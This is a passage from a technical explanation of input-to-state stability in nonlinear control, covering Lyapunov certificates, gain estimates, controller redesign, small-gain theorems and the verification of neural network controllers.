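The same proof covers local ISS if the inequality holds only near the equilibrium. It also shows that the influence of the starting state dies out exponentially if V' ≤ −aV whenever the state is large relative to the disturbance, and if V lies between k₁|x|^p and k₂|x|^p for the same power p. Exponential decay of V alone is not enough, since V = sinh² z decays exponentially for the earlier system z' = −tanh z, although z itself does not.

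### Where the function comes from

The converse direction starts with an ISS system and has to produce a V. It uses the robustness margin ρ that every ISS system has. Any perturbation within the margin, |d| ≤ ρ(|x|), has the form d = ρ(|x|)v, where v is a signal of size at most 1. The system

x' = f(x, ρ(|x|)v)

then converges for every choice of v, with one β for all of them. A theorem of Lin, Sontag and Wang says that a system with this uniform stability has a smooth V for which V' ≤ −α(|x|) at every state and every |v| ≤ 1.

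This V satisfies the implication form with χ = ρ⁻¹. If |x| ≥ ρ⁻¹(|d|), then |d| ≤ ρ(|x|), so d = ρ(|x|)v for some v with |v| ≤ 1, and hence V' ≤ −α(|x|). A slight modification of V gives the dissipative form.

The converse theorem of Lin, Sontag and Wang guarantees that a suitable V exists for every ISS loop, but gives no practical way to find it. Roughly, they define V at a state x through the worst trajectory that any v could produce from x, and then smooth the result. Evaluating such a V would require the solutions that Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid. When a candidate V fails, either the loop is not ISS or the candidate was a poor choice, and we cannot tell which from the failure alone. People guess V from physical energy, compute it from a linear model, or search for it by computer, as is usual for neural network controllers.

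### Two gains worked out

Take x' = −x − x³ + d and V = x²/2. Then

V' = −x² − x⁴ + xd ≤ −|x|·(|x| + |x|³ − |d|),

so V falls while |d| is less than |x| + |x|³. If |d| never exceeds 2, V falls wherever |x| is above 1, since 1 + 1³ = 2, and in the long run |x| is at most 1. A constant disturbance of 2 holds the state at exactly 1, so the bound cannot be improved. In general the gain at disturbance level D is the number r that solves r + r³ = D. It is 0.099 for D = 0.1, 2 for D = 10 and 10 for D = 1,010. The linear term limits the effect of small disturbances and the cubic term that of large ones.

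This calculation skipped a detail. The implication form requires V to fall at a definite rate, but the rate can be zero when |d| = |x| + |x|³. The condition must therefore limit the disturbance to a fraction of the restoring term. If that fraction is nine tenths, then V' ≤ −0.1(x² + x⁴), and the bound for |d| ≤ 2 is 1.05. If it is half, the guaranteed rate of decrease is five times as large, but the bound rises to 1.38. Any fraction below 1 is allowed, so the long-run limit is still 1.

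For a discrete-time example, suppose that someone has shown that

V(k+1) ≤ 0.9V(k) + |w(k)|²,

where V(k) is short for V(x(k)). Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

V(k) ≤ 0.9^k·V(0) + (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …)·max|w|² ≤ 0.9^k·V(0) + 10·max|w|².

In the long run V is at most 10 times the largest |w|², so if |w| is at most 0.1, V is at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. A lower bound on V turns this into a bound on the state. If V(x) ≥ |x|², the state ends up within √0.1, or 0.316, of equilibrium, and the gain is √10, about 3.16. The effect of the starting state shrinks by a factor of 0.949 per step, rather than 0.9, because bounding |x| means taking the square root of V. If V(x) ≤ 4|x|² as well, the transient is at most 2·0.949^k·|x(0)|.

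### Why the computed gain is usually too large

A gain read off a certificate is an upper limit on the effect of a disturbance. Simulation gives a lower limit, since a disturbance of size 1 that holds the state at 100 rules out any gain below 100 at that level. The distance between the two can be enormous, even for the linear system with two state variables from earlier:

x₁' = −x₁ + 100x₂,  x₂' = −x₂ + d.

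Its gain cannot be below 100, and the integral formula for linear systems gives just over 100.

Now compute a gain from a standard quadratic certificate. Take V = xᵀPx, with the matrix P chosen so that V' = −|x|² when there is no disturbance. For this system

V = 0.5x₁² + 50x₁x₂ + 2500.5x₂²,

and with the disturbance V' = −|x|² + (50x₁ + 5001x₂)d. V is sure to fall once |x| exceeds about 5,001|d|, so χ(r) is about 5,001r. The smallest and largest eigenvalues of P are c₁ ≈ 0.25 and c₂ ≈ 2,501, and V lies between c₁|x|² and c₂|x|². The formula γ = α₁⁻¹(α₂(χ)) therefore multiplies χ by √(c₂/c₁), the square root of the condition number of P, which is about 100. The resulting gain is about 500,000, some 5,000 times the true one.

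The factor of 100 comes from the shape of the level sets of V, which in this example are ellipses 100 times as long as they are wide. The proof requires a level set that contains the whole circle of radius χ(D), and the smallest such ellipse extends a distance of 100χ(D) from its center along its long axis.

A better V removes most of the excess. With V = (x₁/100)² + x₂²,

V' = −V − (x₁/100 − x₂)² + 2x₂d ≤ −V + 2√V·|d|,

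so √V ends up at or below 2|d|. Since |x| is at most 100√V, the gain is 200, only twice the true value. The ellipses of this V are just as elongated as before. It does better because it weighs the two variables according to how the disturbance actually moves them, and because the calculation stays in terms of V until the last line. Someone who first converted to |x| would find that V falls once |x| ≥ 200|d|, apply the general formula, and end up with a gain of 20,000 from the same function.

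The inequalities along the way lose something too. To separate the state from the disturbance in a product, people commonly use 2ab ≤ s·a² + b²/s, which holds for every s > 0. For the system x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k), whose true gain is 10, this gives with V = x²

V(k+1) ≤ 0.81(1 + s)·V(k) + (1 + 1/s)·w(k)².

With s = 1/9, the right-hand side is 0.9V + 10w² and the gain is exactly 10. With s = 0.2, the gain is 14.6. With s = 0.25, the factor in front of V exceeds 1 and the inequality no longer proves a bound, although the system and V are unchanged.

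Dropping an inconvenient term can loosen the bound more than a bad choice of s does. In the example with the cubic term, xd ≤ x²/2 + d²/2 gives V' ≤ −x²/2 − x⁴ + d²/2. Discarding −x⁴ leaves the simpler V' ≤ −V + d²/2, which gives exponential decay and a linear gain of 1. But the bound on |x| is then 2 instead of 1 for |d| ≤ 2, and 1,010 instead of 10 for |d| ≤ 1,010.

Elongated level sets can also make the region a local certificate covers much smaller than the region where the decrease condition was checked. Suppose the condition holds only within distance R of equilibrium. The argument then works only for level sets that fit inside that ball, and the largest ball of starting states inside such a level set has radius R/√(c₂/c₁). With R = 1 and a condition number c₂/c₁ of 10,000, that radius is 0.01. The disturbance must also be small enough for χ(|d|) to stay within the smaller radius.

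A large computed gain is thus weak evidence that a loop is fragile. Before redesigning the controller, it is worth trying another V, or running the loop under a constant disturbance to compare the measured gain with the computed one.

### Grüne's quantitative version

Even the exact gain says little about timing. The term γ(max|d|) stays at the level of the largest disturbance, even if that was a single gust long ago. One can restart the bound at a later time, but this recovers the decay only indirectly. Grüne, in *Input–to–state dynamical stability and its Lyapunov function characterization*, lets the effect of every past disturbance fade explicitly. A system is input-to-state dynamically stable (ISDS) if

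|x(t)| ≤ max{ μ(σ(|x(0)|), t), max over τ ≤ t of μ(γ(|d(τ)|), t − τ) }.

Here σ limits the overshoot, γ is the gain, and μ is a class KL function that also satisfies μ(r, 0) = r and μ(r, t + s) = μ(μ(r, t), s). The second property means that decay for time t followed by decay for time s is the same as decay for time t + s, as with r·e^(−t). In this definition, a disturbance at time τ acts like a new starting state of size γ(|d(τ)|), which decays from then on.

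For x' = −x + d, take V = |x| and let the disturbance cancel up to a fraction λ of the restoring term. Whenever |x| ≥ |d|/λ, V falls at a rate of at least (1 − λ)V, so γ(r) = r/λ and μ(r, t) = r·e^(−(1−λ)t). With λ = ½, a disturbance of 1 that stops at t = 1 contributes at most 2e^(−(t−1)/2), which is 0.013 at t = 11. The ordinary ISS bound, applied from time zero, would still allow a state of 1 at that time. Raising λ to 0.9 lowers the gain from 2 to 1.11 but slows the guaranteed decay from e^(−t/2) to e^(−t/10). This trade-off comes from the maximum in the definition. The sum form of the ISS bound for the same system has both a gain of 1 and a decay of e^(−t).

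Every ISDS system is ISS, and Grüne shows that every ISS system is also ISDS. If a system satisfies the maximum form of the ISS bound with some gain, it is ISDS with any slightly larger gain.

The main advantage lies in the Lyapunov function. As Dashkovskiy and colleagues point out, the threshold χ of an ISS-Lyapunov function generally differs from the gain γ in the ISS bound, whereas for ISDS the two coincide. An ISDS-Lyapunov function satisfies

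|x| ≤ V(x) ≤ σ(|x|), and V(x) ≥ γ(|d|) implies V' ≤ −g(V(x)),

where g is the decay law of μ, so that μ' = −g(μ). The threshold is stated in terms of V, and V is never smaller than |x|, so one can read off γ without converting back and forth. Conversely, every ISDS system has a V that reproduces its overshoot, gain and decay rate exactly, though this V may be discontinuous. A V that is smooth away from zero comes as close to the exact values as desired.

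This makes the step from V to the bound exact, but it does not supply a good V. Grüne defines the exact V(x) as the smallest b for which the bound, with b in place of σ(|x(0)|), holds from x under all disturbances, so computing it still requires all the solutions. For linear systems with a quadratic V, Grüne's gain still contains the factor √(c₂/c₁), and the standard certificate for the two-variable system still gives a gain of at least 500,000.

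With a suitable V the numbers are good. For x' = −x³ + d, the true gain is the cube root of |d|. Dashkovskiy and colleagues reserve half of the restoring term for the decrease and obtain the bound (2|d|)^(1/3), which is 26% too large. Grüne reserves a quarter and obtains (4|d|/3)^(1/3), which is 10% too large, together with the decay estimate

μ(r, t) = r/√(1 + r²t/2).

From a starting state of 10, this guarantees 0.14 after 100 units of time, and the undisturbed system actually reaches 0.07.

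An ISDS gain also provides an explicit robustness margin, which is hard to extract from an ISS bound alone. Under any perturbation of size at most γ⁻¹(|x|), the state still converges with the same overshoot and at the same guaranteed rate. In this example γ⁻¹(r) is ¾r³, and the system stops converging when the perturbation reaches r³. Grüne's theorem allows a perturbation that doesn't vanish at equilibrium, such as a model error of up to ¾|x|³ or 0.001, whichever is larger. The state then ends up within γ(0.001), or 0.11, of the equilibrium.

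## Redesigning a controller and combining stable parts

A Lyapunov function can also help to repair a fragile loop. In the 1989 paper that introduced ISS, Sontag proved that whenever a smooth feedback law stabilises a system, there is also a smooth law that makes the loop ISS to errors in the control. The result applies to systems that are affine in the control,

x' = h(x) + G(x)u,

where the state may multiply the control but u itself enters linearly. Many mechanical systems have this form, because forces and torques enter Newton's equations linearly.

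### The correction term

Let K₁ be a stabilising control law, and let V be a Lyapunov function for the undisturbed loop, with V' ≤ −α(|x|) and α of class K-infinity. Let b(x) = ∇V(x)G(x), the rate at which one unit of control raises V. An actuator error d adds b(x)·d to V'. In a fragile loop, b grows so quickly with distance from the origin that this term can exceed α(|x|).

The remedy is to subtract b from the control law:

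u = K₁(x) − b(x) + d.

(With several controls, b is a row vector and has to be transposed.) The rate of change of V is now at most −α(|x|) − |b|² + b·d. Completing the square gives

−|b|² + b·d = −|b − d/2|² + |d|²/4 ≤ |d|²/4,

and therefore

V' ≤ −α(|x|) + |d|²/4.

This is the dissipative form of the ISS condition. The correction works because an actuator error can raise V quickly only where the actuator can also lower V quickly. Malisoff and Sontag give the same formula in *Asymptotic Controllability and Input-to-State Stabilization*. Subtracting c·b instead of b, for some c > 0, changes the last term to |d|²/(4c), so a stronger correction reduces the effect of the disturbance.

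The correction depends on V and G but not on the formula for K₁. If a V for the trained loop is available, an engineer can therefore add the correction to the output of a trained network without retraining it. If the inequality for V holds only in some region, the guarantee also holds only in some region.

### The opening example, repaired

For Sontag's system x' = x + (x² + 1)u with u = −2x/(x² + 1), the obvious choice V = x²/2 gives b = x(x² + 1), so the formula subtracts x³ + x from the control. The earlier repair subtracted only x. It comes from the same formula with V = ½·ln(1 + x²), whose slope x/(1 + x²) cancels the factor x² + 1 and leaves b = x. (For this V the undisturbed decrease is x²/(1 + x²), which is bounded, so the general argument is not quite enough. But the correction contributes −x² + xd ≤ −x²/2 + d²/2, which supplies the missing growth.)

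With the smaller correction the loop is

x' = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d.

At distance |x| the restoring terms can withstand any disturbance smaller than

(2|x| + |x|³)/(x² + 1) = |x| + |x|/(x² + 1).

The original loop could withstand only disturbances up to the size of the second term, which never exceeds ½. The sum of the two terms increases with |x| and equals 1.5 at |x| = 1, so if |d| is at most 1.5, |x| falls whenever it is above 1. A state that starts with |x| ≤ 1 stays in that range, and any other state approaches or enters it. A constant disturbance of 1.5 attains this bound, because the state then converges to the only equilibrium, x = 1, where x' = −2 − 1 + 2·1.5 = 0. The earlier gain γ(r) = r gives a looser bound of |x| ≤ 1.5.

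### What the repair costs

At x = 100, the original law commands −0.02 and the repaired one −100.02. The version derived from V = x²/2 commands about −1,000,100, and its only benefit is a somewhat tighter bound, at most 0.75 instead of 1 for disturbances up to 1.5. The choice of V therefore affects the control effort a good deal, even though the theorem holds regardless of that choice.

Total control energy rises much less than the peak command because the large command lasts only a moment. Starting from x = 100, the original law uses 2.0, the least possible. Without disturbances, the repaired law uses ½·ln(1 + x²/2) more, for a total of 6.3.

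Real actuators have limits, so suppose the motor in this example can deliver at most 2 in either direction. The repaired law then saturates when |x| exceeds 1, and beyond that point the loop withstands disturbances up to 2 − |x|/(x² + 1), which is more than 1.5. The bound |x| ≤ 1 for |d| ≤ 1.5 still holds from every starting state. However, a constant disturbance of 2 cancels the saturated motor, and the state then grows exponentially, so the loop is no longer ISS but only small-disturbance ISS.

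It helps that this system's motor becomes more effective further from the origin. For x' = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, no control law can bring back a state with |x| > 1, even without disturbances. *On Saturation, Discontinuities, and Delays, in iISS and ISS Feedback Control Redesign* develops correction formulas of the same family for systems that combine actuator limits, delays and discontinuities.

The theorem also needs the control to enter linearly. Malisoff and Sontag give the counterexample

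x' = −x + x²u²,

which is stable with u = 0. Let u = K(x) + d for any continuous law K, and let d have size 1 and the same sign as K(x). Then u² is at least 1 and x' ≥ x² − x, so every state that starts above 1 escapes to infinity in finite time. With disturbances of at most 0.1, the same happens to every state above 100. Squaring removes the sign of the control, so the controller has no way of pushing back. Malisoff and Sontag show that a continuously stabilisable system of this general kind can still be made ISS if the disturbance first passes through a suitable state-dependent factor. In this example, K = 0 and the factor 1/(1 + x²) will do. That is useful in theory, but an engineer rarely gets to choose how a disturbance enters.

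### Sensor errors are different

A sensor error e makes the controller compute K(x + e) instead of K(x). The difference, K(x + e) − K(x), affects the system just as an actuator error would, so a loop that is ISS to actuator errors tolerates it if the difference stays bounded. In the repaired example without motor limits, the slope of K lies between −3 and −0.75, so a sensor error of up to 0.5 acts like an actuator error of at most 1.5, and |x| again ends up at or below 1. Sensor errors are a problem when K gets steeper as |x| grows, because the same sensor error then acts like an ever larger actuator error.

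For some systems no choice of K avoids this. The control theorist Randy Freeman constructed a system with two state variables that is affine in the control and easy to stabilise, but that no continuous law u = K(x + e) can protect against sensor errors, however small. Sanfelice and Teel, in *On hybrid controllers that induce input-to-state stability with respect to measurement noise*, write the system out and simplify it by a change of coordinates. Rotate the state x about the origin by an angle of −|x|² radians and call the result η. In these coordinates,

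η₁' = −η₁,  η₂' = |η|²η₂ + u.

The control law u = −|η|²η₂ − η₂ turns the second equation into η₂' = −η₂, or η₂' = −η₂ + d when there is an actuator error d. A rotation preserves length, so |η| = |x|, and the loop is ISS to actuator errors with a gain of 1.

But the controller has to compute η from the measured x, and the angle |x|² changes faster as |x| grows. At |x| = 100, moving outwards by 0.0157 changes the angle by half a turn. Suppose the true state is η = (0, 100) and the sensor overstates |x| by 0.0157. The computed η₂ is then about −100, the command is about +1,000,000 instead of −1,000,000, and η₂ rises at a rate of two million.

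A better choice of K does not help. Suppose that sensor errors can be as large as ε, and consider the two states η = (0, r) and η = (0, −s) with s² = r² + π. In the original coordinates they lie on the same ray from the origin, a distance π/(r + s) apart. If r is greater than π/(4ε), this distance is less than 2ε, so the sensor can report the point halfway between them in either case. To reduce |η|, the control value at that measurement must be less than −r³ if the true state is the first, and more than s³ if it is the second. No single value meets both conditions, but ISS would require both, since η₁ stays at zero here and η₂ has to pass through every value on its way to the origin. With ε = 0.01, the conflict begins about 79 from the origin. Freeman reaches the stronger conclusion that, under any such law, arbitrarily small sensor errors can drive the state to infinity in finite time.

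The conflict arises only at distant states. Sanfelice and Teel note that, as with actuator errors, a continuous system under a continuous stabilising controller tolerates some level of sensor error from any bounded set of starting states, although that level can be very small.

Adding memory to the controller removes the conflict. Sanfelice and Teel's controller relies on the measured distance from the origin, which is never wrong by more than |e|, and finds the sign of the command by trial. It pushes one way and reverses if the measured distance has roughly doubled since the last switch. The resulting loop is practically ISS to sensor errors, with a leftover constant as small as desired, and the design requires no knowledge of how large the errors are. However, the command must be at least 181 times the cube of the distance, compared with about one times the cube for the error-free law.

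Chung Siong Fah (1999), in *Input-to-state stability with respect to measurement disturbances for one-dimensional systems*, gives counterexamples showing that time-invariant feedback laws can fail to make a system ISS to sensor errors, even when it has only one state variable. If such a system is affine in the control and some continuous law stabilises it, a continuous law that varies periodically in time makes it ISS to sensor errors.

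Controllers that jump between actions have a separate problem that does not depend on distance. Sontag describes a shopping cart that can't slide sideways and must turn either clockwise or counterclockwise to reach its target. If the true state is just to one side of the point where the decision changes and the sensor places it on the other, the cart turns the wrong way, back towards that point. Repeated errors can hold it there, chattering. One remedy is to hold each decision long enough for the cart to get clear of that point. The sampling interval then has a lower limit set by the sensor error as well as the usual upper limit.

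### Acting on estimated states

Many controllers never receive the full state. A robot may measure its joint angles and estimate their velocities, so its controller computes K(x̂), where x̂ is the estimate. The estimation error x̂ − x acts as e. A policy trained on the exact state in a simulator but run on an estimate in the real machine is therefore exposed to sensor-type errors. A proof of ISS to actuator errors does not cover these unless K is also shown to be sufficiently flat.

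The estimator needs a guarantee too. For linear systems, one can design the controller and the estimator separately and combine them safely, but this fails in general for nonlinear systems. *Global stabilization by output feedback* (Mazenc, Praly and Dayawansa, 1994) gives examples of fully observable systems that can be stabilised globally with state feedback, but not by any controller that uses only the measured output. A main obstacle is that an unmeasured part of the state can escape to infinity before the controller can detect it from the measurements.

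*Nonlinear Observers Robust to Measurement Disturbances in an ISS Sense* studies estimators whose error is ISS with respect to sensor noise as long as the system's state and control remain bounded. Several well-known designs have this property and others do not. When a controller uses the estimate, this condition makes the argument circular, because the state may remain bounded only if the estimate is good. Whether the combination works depends on how the estimator and controller affect each other.

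### Chains

The simplest combination is a chain, in which x drives z but z does not act back on x:

z' = f(z, x),  x' = g(x, d).

If both parts are merely stable on their own, the chain can still fail. Take

z' = −z + z²x,  x' = −x.

With x = 0 the first equation is z' = −z, so each part by itself converges exponentially. But the product p = xz satisfies p' = p² − 2p, which grows without bound from any p above 2. If x starts at 1 and z at 4, z reaches infinity at t = 0.35, when x is still 0.71, even with no outside disturbance. A faster controller, x' = −kx, only raises the threshold from 2 to k + 1.

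The trouble is that z is not ISS when x is its input. If both parts are ISS, the chain is ISS, and one can prove it by adding two Lyapunov functions. Sontag chooses them so that

V₁' ≤ −α(|z|) + θ(|x|),  V₂' ≤ −2θ(|x|) + σ(|d|).

The sum W = V₁ + V₂ then satisfies W' ≤ −α(|z|) − θ(|x|) + σ(|d|), because the decrease in V₂ offsets any increase in V₁ caused by x.

The first two functions chosen rarely match. For z' = −z + x² and x' = −x + d, choosing V₁ = z² gives V₁' ≤ −z² + x⁴. The usual V₂ = x² decreases only like x², which is too slow to offset the x⁴ term when x is large. Using V₂ = x⁴ instead gives V₂' ≤ −x⁴ + d⁴. Then W = V₁ + 2V₂ = z² + 2x⁴ works for the combined system, because W' ≤ −z² − x⁴ + 2d⁴. Such a rescaling always exists.

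The gain of a chain is the composition of the gains of its parts. Here x ends up within max|d| of zero, and z within the square of that. In a chain of five parts that each have a gain of 3, the gain from the disturbance to the last part can be 243, so a long chain may be ISS and still amplify disturbances badly. Jiang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for practical ISS.

Designers use chains deliberately. A satellite with two pairs of jets has, in suitable coordinates, the equations x₁' = x₂x₃, x₂' = u₁ and x₃' = u₂, so neither jet acts on x₁ directly. Sontag uses the controls

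u₁ = −x₁ − x₂ − x₂x₃ + d₁,  u₂ = −x₃ + x₁² + 2x₁x₂x₃ + d₂.

They look arbitrary until one introduces z₂ = x₁ + x₂ and z₃ = x₃ − x₁². Then z₂' = −z₂ + d₁ and z₃' = −z₃ + d₂, and these two drive

x₁' = −x₁³ + z₂x₁² − z₃x₁ + z₂z₃.

When z₂ and z₃ are bounded, the cubic term dominates for large x₁, so this part is ISS. The whole satellite is therefore ISS with respect to errors in both jets.

### Loops and the small-gain theorem

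When z also acts back on x, stability of the parts is no longer enough, even if both are ISS. Consider

x₁' = −x₁ + a·x₂ + d,  x₂' = −x₂ + 1.5x₁.

The gain from x₂ to x₁ is a, and the gain from x₁ to x₂ is 1.5, so a change in x₁ comes back around the loop multiplied by up to 1.5a. With a = 0.5 this factor is 0.75, and the total change in x₁ is at most 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4 times the original disturbance. Under a constant disturbance d = 0.1, the state settles at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.6. With a = 0.8 the factor is 1.2, and the state grows without bound, roughly like e^(0.095t), even after the disturbance has ended. One of the gains may exceed 1, as it does here, provided their product is below 1.

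For nonlinear gains, the product becomes a composition. Suppose that each part satisfies the maximum form of the ISS bound, and let M₁ and M₂ be the largest values of |x₁| and |x₂| up to some time. Then

M₁ ≤ max{c₁, γ₁(M₂)},  M₂ ≤ max{c₂, γ₂(M₁)},

where c₁ and c₂ collect the effects of the starting states and outside disturbances. Inserting the second bound into the first gives

M₁ ≤ max{c₁, γ₁(c₂), γ₁(γ₂(M₁))}.

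If γ₁(γ₂(r)) < r for every r > 0, the last entry is smaller than M₁ and cannot be the maximum, so we can drop it. The remaining entries bound M₁ in terms of only the starting states and the disturbances. Repeating the argument at later times, when the effects of the starting states have faded, gives the long-run bound.

With sums in place of maxima, the condition γ₁(γ₂(r)) < r is slightly too weak. In the loop

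x₁' = −x₁ + x₂,  x₂' = −x₂ + x₁²/(1 + |x₁|) + d,

the composed gain r²/(1 + r) is always less than r, but the difference never reaches 1. Under a constant disturbance of 2, starting from zero, x₁ + x₂ grows at a rate of at least 1 forever. The theorem of Jiang and colleagues therefore asks for a margin that grows without limit: for some class K-infinity functions ρ₁ and ρ₂, the composition must stay at or below r even after each gain has been enlarged, from γ(r) to γ(r) + ρ(γ(r)).

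If the condition holds only for r above some level, the loop is still practically ISS. For x₁' = −x₁³ + x₂ and x₂' = −x₂ + 2x₁, the composed gain is the cube root of 2r, which is less than r only when r exceeds √2. The equilibrium at zero is unstable, and nearby states typically settle at x₁ = √2 or −√2.

A loop can fail the condition and still be stable, because gains ignore signs. With a = −0.8 in the linear example, the gains are still 0.8 and 1.5, but x₂ now opposes x₁ and the loop is stable. A stable loop can also fail the condition because a poorly chosen V leads to overestimated gains.

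When the condition really fails, redesigning one part may be enough to restore it. In the unstable example, strengthening the decay of x₁ from −x₁ to −1.5x₁ reduces the first gain from 0.8 to 0.53 and the product to 0.8. Jiang and colleagues prove that for a class of systems with a linear core, feedback can achieve practically any chosen gain, so a designer can fit the controller to the gain of the rest of the loop. Mironchenko presents versions of the theorem for larger networks, including those with infinitely many parts.

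The same calculation can resolve the circular argument about estimators. Suppose that the state ends up within 4 times the largest estimation error, and that the estimation error ends up within 0.2 times the largest state, plus 0.01 from sensor noise. The product of the two factors is 0.8, which is less than 1, so the combination passes. If both bounds hold from every starting state, the estimation error is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05 in the long run, and the state is at most 0.2. If the estimator's factor were 0.25 instead of 0.2, the product would be 1 and the calculation would give no bound.

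## Checking a neural network controller

The control laws so far were short enough to analyse by hand. A neural network controller can have thousands of weights, all of which appear in the formula for V', and V is often a neural network too. The ISS-Lyapunov condition is still an inequality in x and d, but we now need a computer to find V and prove the inequality for infinitely many states.

### The propose-and-refute loop

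Write the system as x' = f(x, u, d) and the network controller as u = π(x). Choose a region of states, a bound on the disturbance and the functions α and σ, and let

F(x, d) = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x), d) + α(|x|) − σ(|d|).

The ISS inequality holds wherever F ≤ 0. Most methods try to achieve this on the whole region by repeating three steps:

1. Train. Sample pairs (x, d) and adjust the weights of V to reduce the average of max(F, 0). If the controller is not fixed, adjust the weights of π as well.
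2. Search. Starting from many pairs, follow the gradient of F uphill. Add every pair with F > 0 to the training samples and go back to step 1.
3. Verify. Once the search finds nothing, run a program that either proves F ≤ 0 on the whole region or returns a place where the proof failed. In the second case, add samples from that place and go back to step 1.

An unsuccessful search proves nothing, but it is cheap, whereas verification can take hours. It therefore makes sense to remove the easy counterexamples first.

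Suppose training produces Sontag's fragile law, so that the closed loop is x' = −x + (x² + 1)d. The task is to verify it for |x| ≤ 3 and |d| ≤ 0.5, using V = x²/2, α(r) = r²/2 and σ(r) = 2r². The search finds a counterexample at x = 3, d = 0.5, where V' is 6 but must be at most −4 to satisfy the inequality. A larger σ would remove this counterexample, but no choice of V or σ can yield a proof that the state stays within 3. A constant disturbance of 0.5 drives the state from x = 3 to infinity, so the controller has to change. Adding the term −x to the control law lowers V' at the same point to −84, and the inequality then holds on the whole region.

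Chang, Roohi and Gao were the first to train a neural controller and a neural V together in such a loop, in 2019, according to *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026). Their systems had known dynamics and no disturbance. Joint training from random weights often fails to converge. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) therefore first train the controller to imitate a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal linear controller for a linearised model. They then train V for that controller, and finally train both networks together.

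How a check treats the disturbance determines what it can prove. ISS needs an inequality with a term σ(|d|), so that a smaller disturbance gives a smaller bound on the state. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) instead uses the worst disturbance within one fixed bound, and proves that the state ends up within a fixed distance of equilibrium. Hu and colleagues, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli, check loops without disturbances, so their results cover only stability. None of these three 2026 papers proves ISS. Two earlier methods based on sum-of-squares programs do, one for ReLU networks and the other for polynomial controllers designed from data.

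### ReLU units as polynomial constraints

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its input z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, uses the fact that y = max(z, 0) holds exactly when

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y(y − z) = 0.

If the dynamics are also polynomial, the whole closed loop can be written exactly as a set of polynomial equations and inequalities in the state, the control, the disturbance and the outputs of the hidden units.

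A sum-of-squares program can then look for a proof. To show that a polynomial is never negative under such constraints, it tries to write the polynomial as a sum of squares plus suitable multiples of the constraints. For example,

z² − y² = (z − y)² − 2y(y − z).

A ReLU with input z and output y satisfies y(z − y) = 0, so z² − y² = (z − y)². A square is never negative, so this identity proves that the output is never larger in size than the input, whatever the input is. For polynomials of a fixed degree, the search for such an identity is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem with reliable solvers.

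For ISS, Korda works in discrete time and asks for

V(k+1) − V(k) ≤ −|x(k)|² + γ|w(k)|²,  V ≥ |x|²,

and minimises the number γ. V may depend on the hidden units as well as on x, so it can follow the kinks in the controller. Summing the inequality over time shows that the loop amplifies the energy of the disturbance by a factor of at most γ.

For the earlier system x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k) with V = px², the smallest possible γ is 100, at p = 10, and this V gives the exact gain of 10. Using only the guarantee V ≥ x² would give 31.6, so it is better to compute the gain from the V that the program returns.

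If the program finds no certificate, the loop may still be ISS, and polynomials of higher degree might prove it. There is no general way to know when to stop raising the degree. Korda shows that no algorithm can decide, for every linear system under a ReLU network, whether the closed loop is globally asymptotically stable. The proof builds a saturation function from two ReLUs, sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1, and relies on an older theorem that stability is undecidable for systems of the form x(k+1) = sat(Dx(k)). Deciding ISS is no easier, because such a system with a disturbance w added is ISS exactly when the undisturbed system is stable. After one step, the disturbed state lies within |w| of a bounded region, and on a bounded region stability implies robustness to small disturbances.

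This result concerns the worst case. In Korda's experiments, every randomly generated stable loop received a certificate, even with V restricted to quadratic functions. Those experiments tested the stability of linear systems without disturbances, so their running times are only a rough guide to how long an ISS proof would take. With 10 state variables, the solver took 1.2 seconds for 100 neurons and 59 seconds for 500. With 50 state variables, it took 46 seconds for 10 neurons, but at 100 neurons the software needed more than two hours just to set up the problem.

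The method does not cover non-polynomial dynamics, or activation functions such as tanh without further approximation, because polynomial constraints cannot describe these functions exactly. Ledesma Martin and Pauli handle non-polynomial dynamics with a mixed-integer program. They divide the region into cells, replace the dynamics in each cell with linear upper and lower bounds, and give each ReLU a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. A solver then computes an upper limit on V(k+1) − V(k) over each cell. If the limit is negative, V decreases everywhere in that cell. They apply this to an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system, both without disturbances. A disturbance could be added to the program as another bounded variable.

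### Branch-and-bound

To prove that a function Φ (for instance, Φ = −F) is never negative on a region, a program can cover the region with boxes and evaluate Φ at the centre of each. If Φ changes by at most K per unit of distance, and the corners of a box are a distance r from its centre, then Φ is at least its central value minus Kr throughout the box. If this lower bound is positive, Φ is positive throughout the box. Otherwise, the program splits the box in two and checks each half. If Φ is negative at a centre, that point is a counterexample.

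A bound on the second derivatives allows much larger boxes. If Φ is 0.1 at the centre and K is 10, the box passes only when r is at most 0.01. If the slope at the centre is only 1 and the second derivatives are at most 10 in size, then Φ ≥ 0.1 − r − 5r², and r can be as large as 0.073. In eight dimensions, making the boxes 7.3 times as wide reduces the number needed by a factor of about eight million.

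Wei and colleagues obtain such bounds with Lipschitz networks, whose layers limit how fast the output can change with the input. They use the weights of each layer to bound the second and third derivatives of the whole network. Limiting the slope of V is little restriction in principle, since multiplying V by a constant does not affect a Lyapunov argument.

Their system has the form x' = f(x, u) + Gd, with a known limit |d| ≤ ε(x) that may depend on the state. Because d enters linearly, the largest amount it can add to V' is |∇V·G|·ε(x), so the program never has to search over d. It checks that

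∇V·f(x, π(x)) + |∇V·G|·ε(x) ≤ −ω(x)

for some positive function ω, at all states of a level set of V that are at least a distance μ from equilibrium. The level set is then invariant, and every trajectory in it ends up in the smallest level set that contains the ball of radius μ. The weakness of this result is that the final bound stays the same if the real disturbance is a tenth of the assumed one.

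One change to the check would give the ISS inequality instead. For any c > 0, the disturbance adds at most |∇V·G|²/(4c) + c|d|² to V'. A program that proves

∇V·f(x, π(x)) + |∇V·G|²/(4c) ≤ −α(|x|)

has therefore proved V' ≤ −α(|x|) + c|d|² for disturbances of every size, again without searching over d. The price is a stronger condition wherever |∇V·G| is large, and training may fail to meet it.

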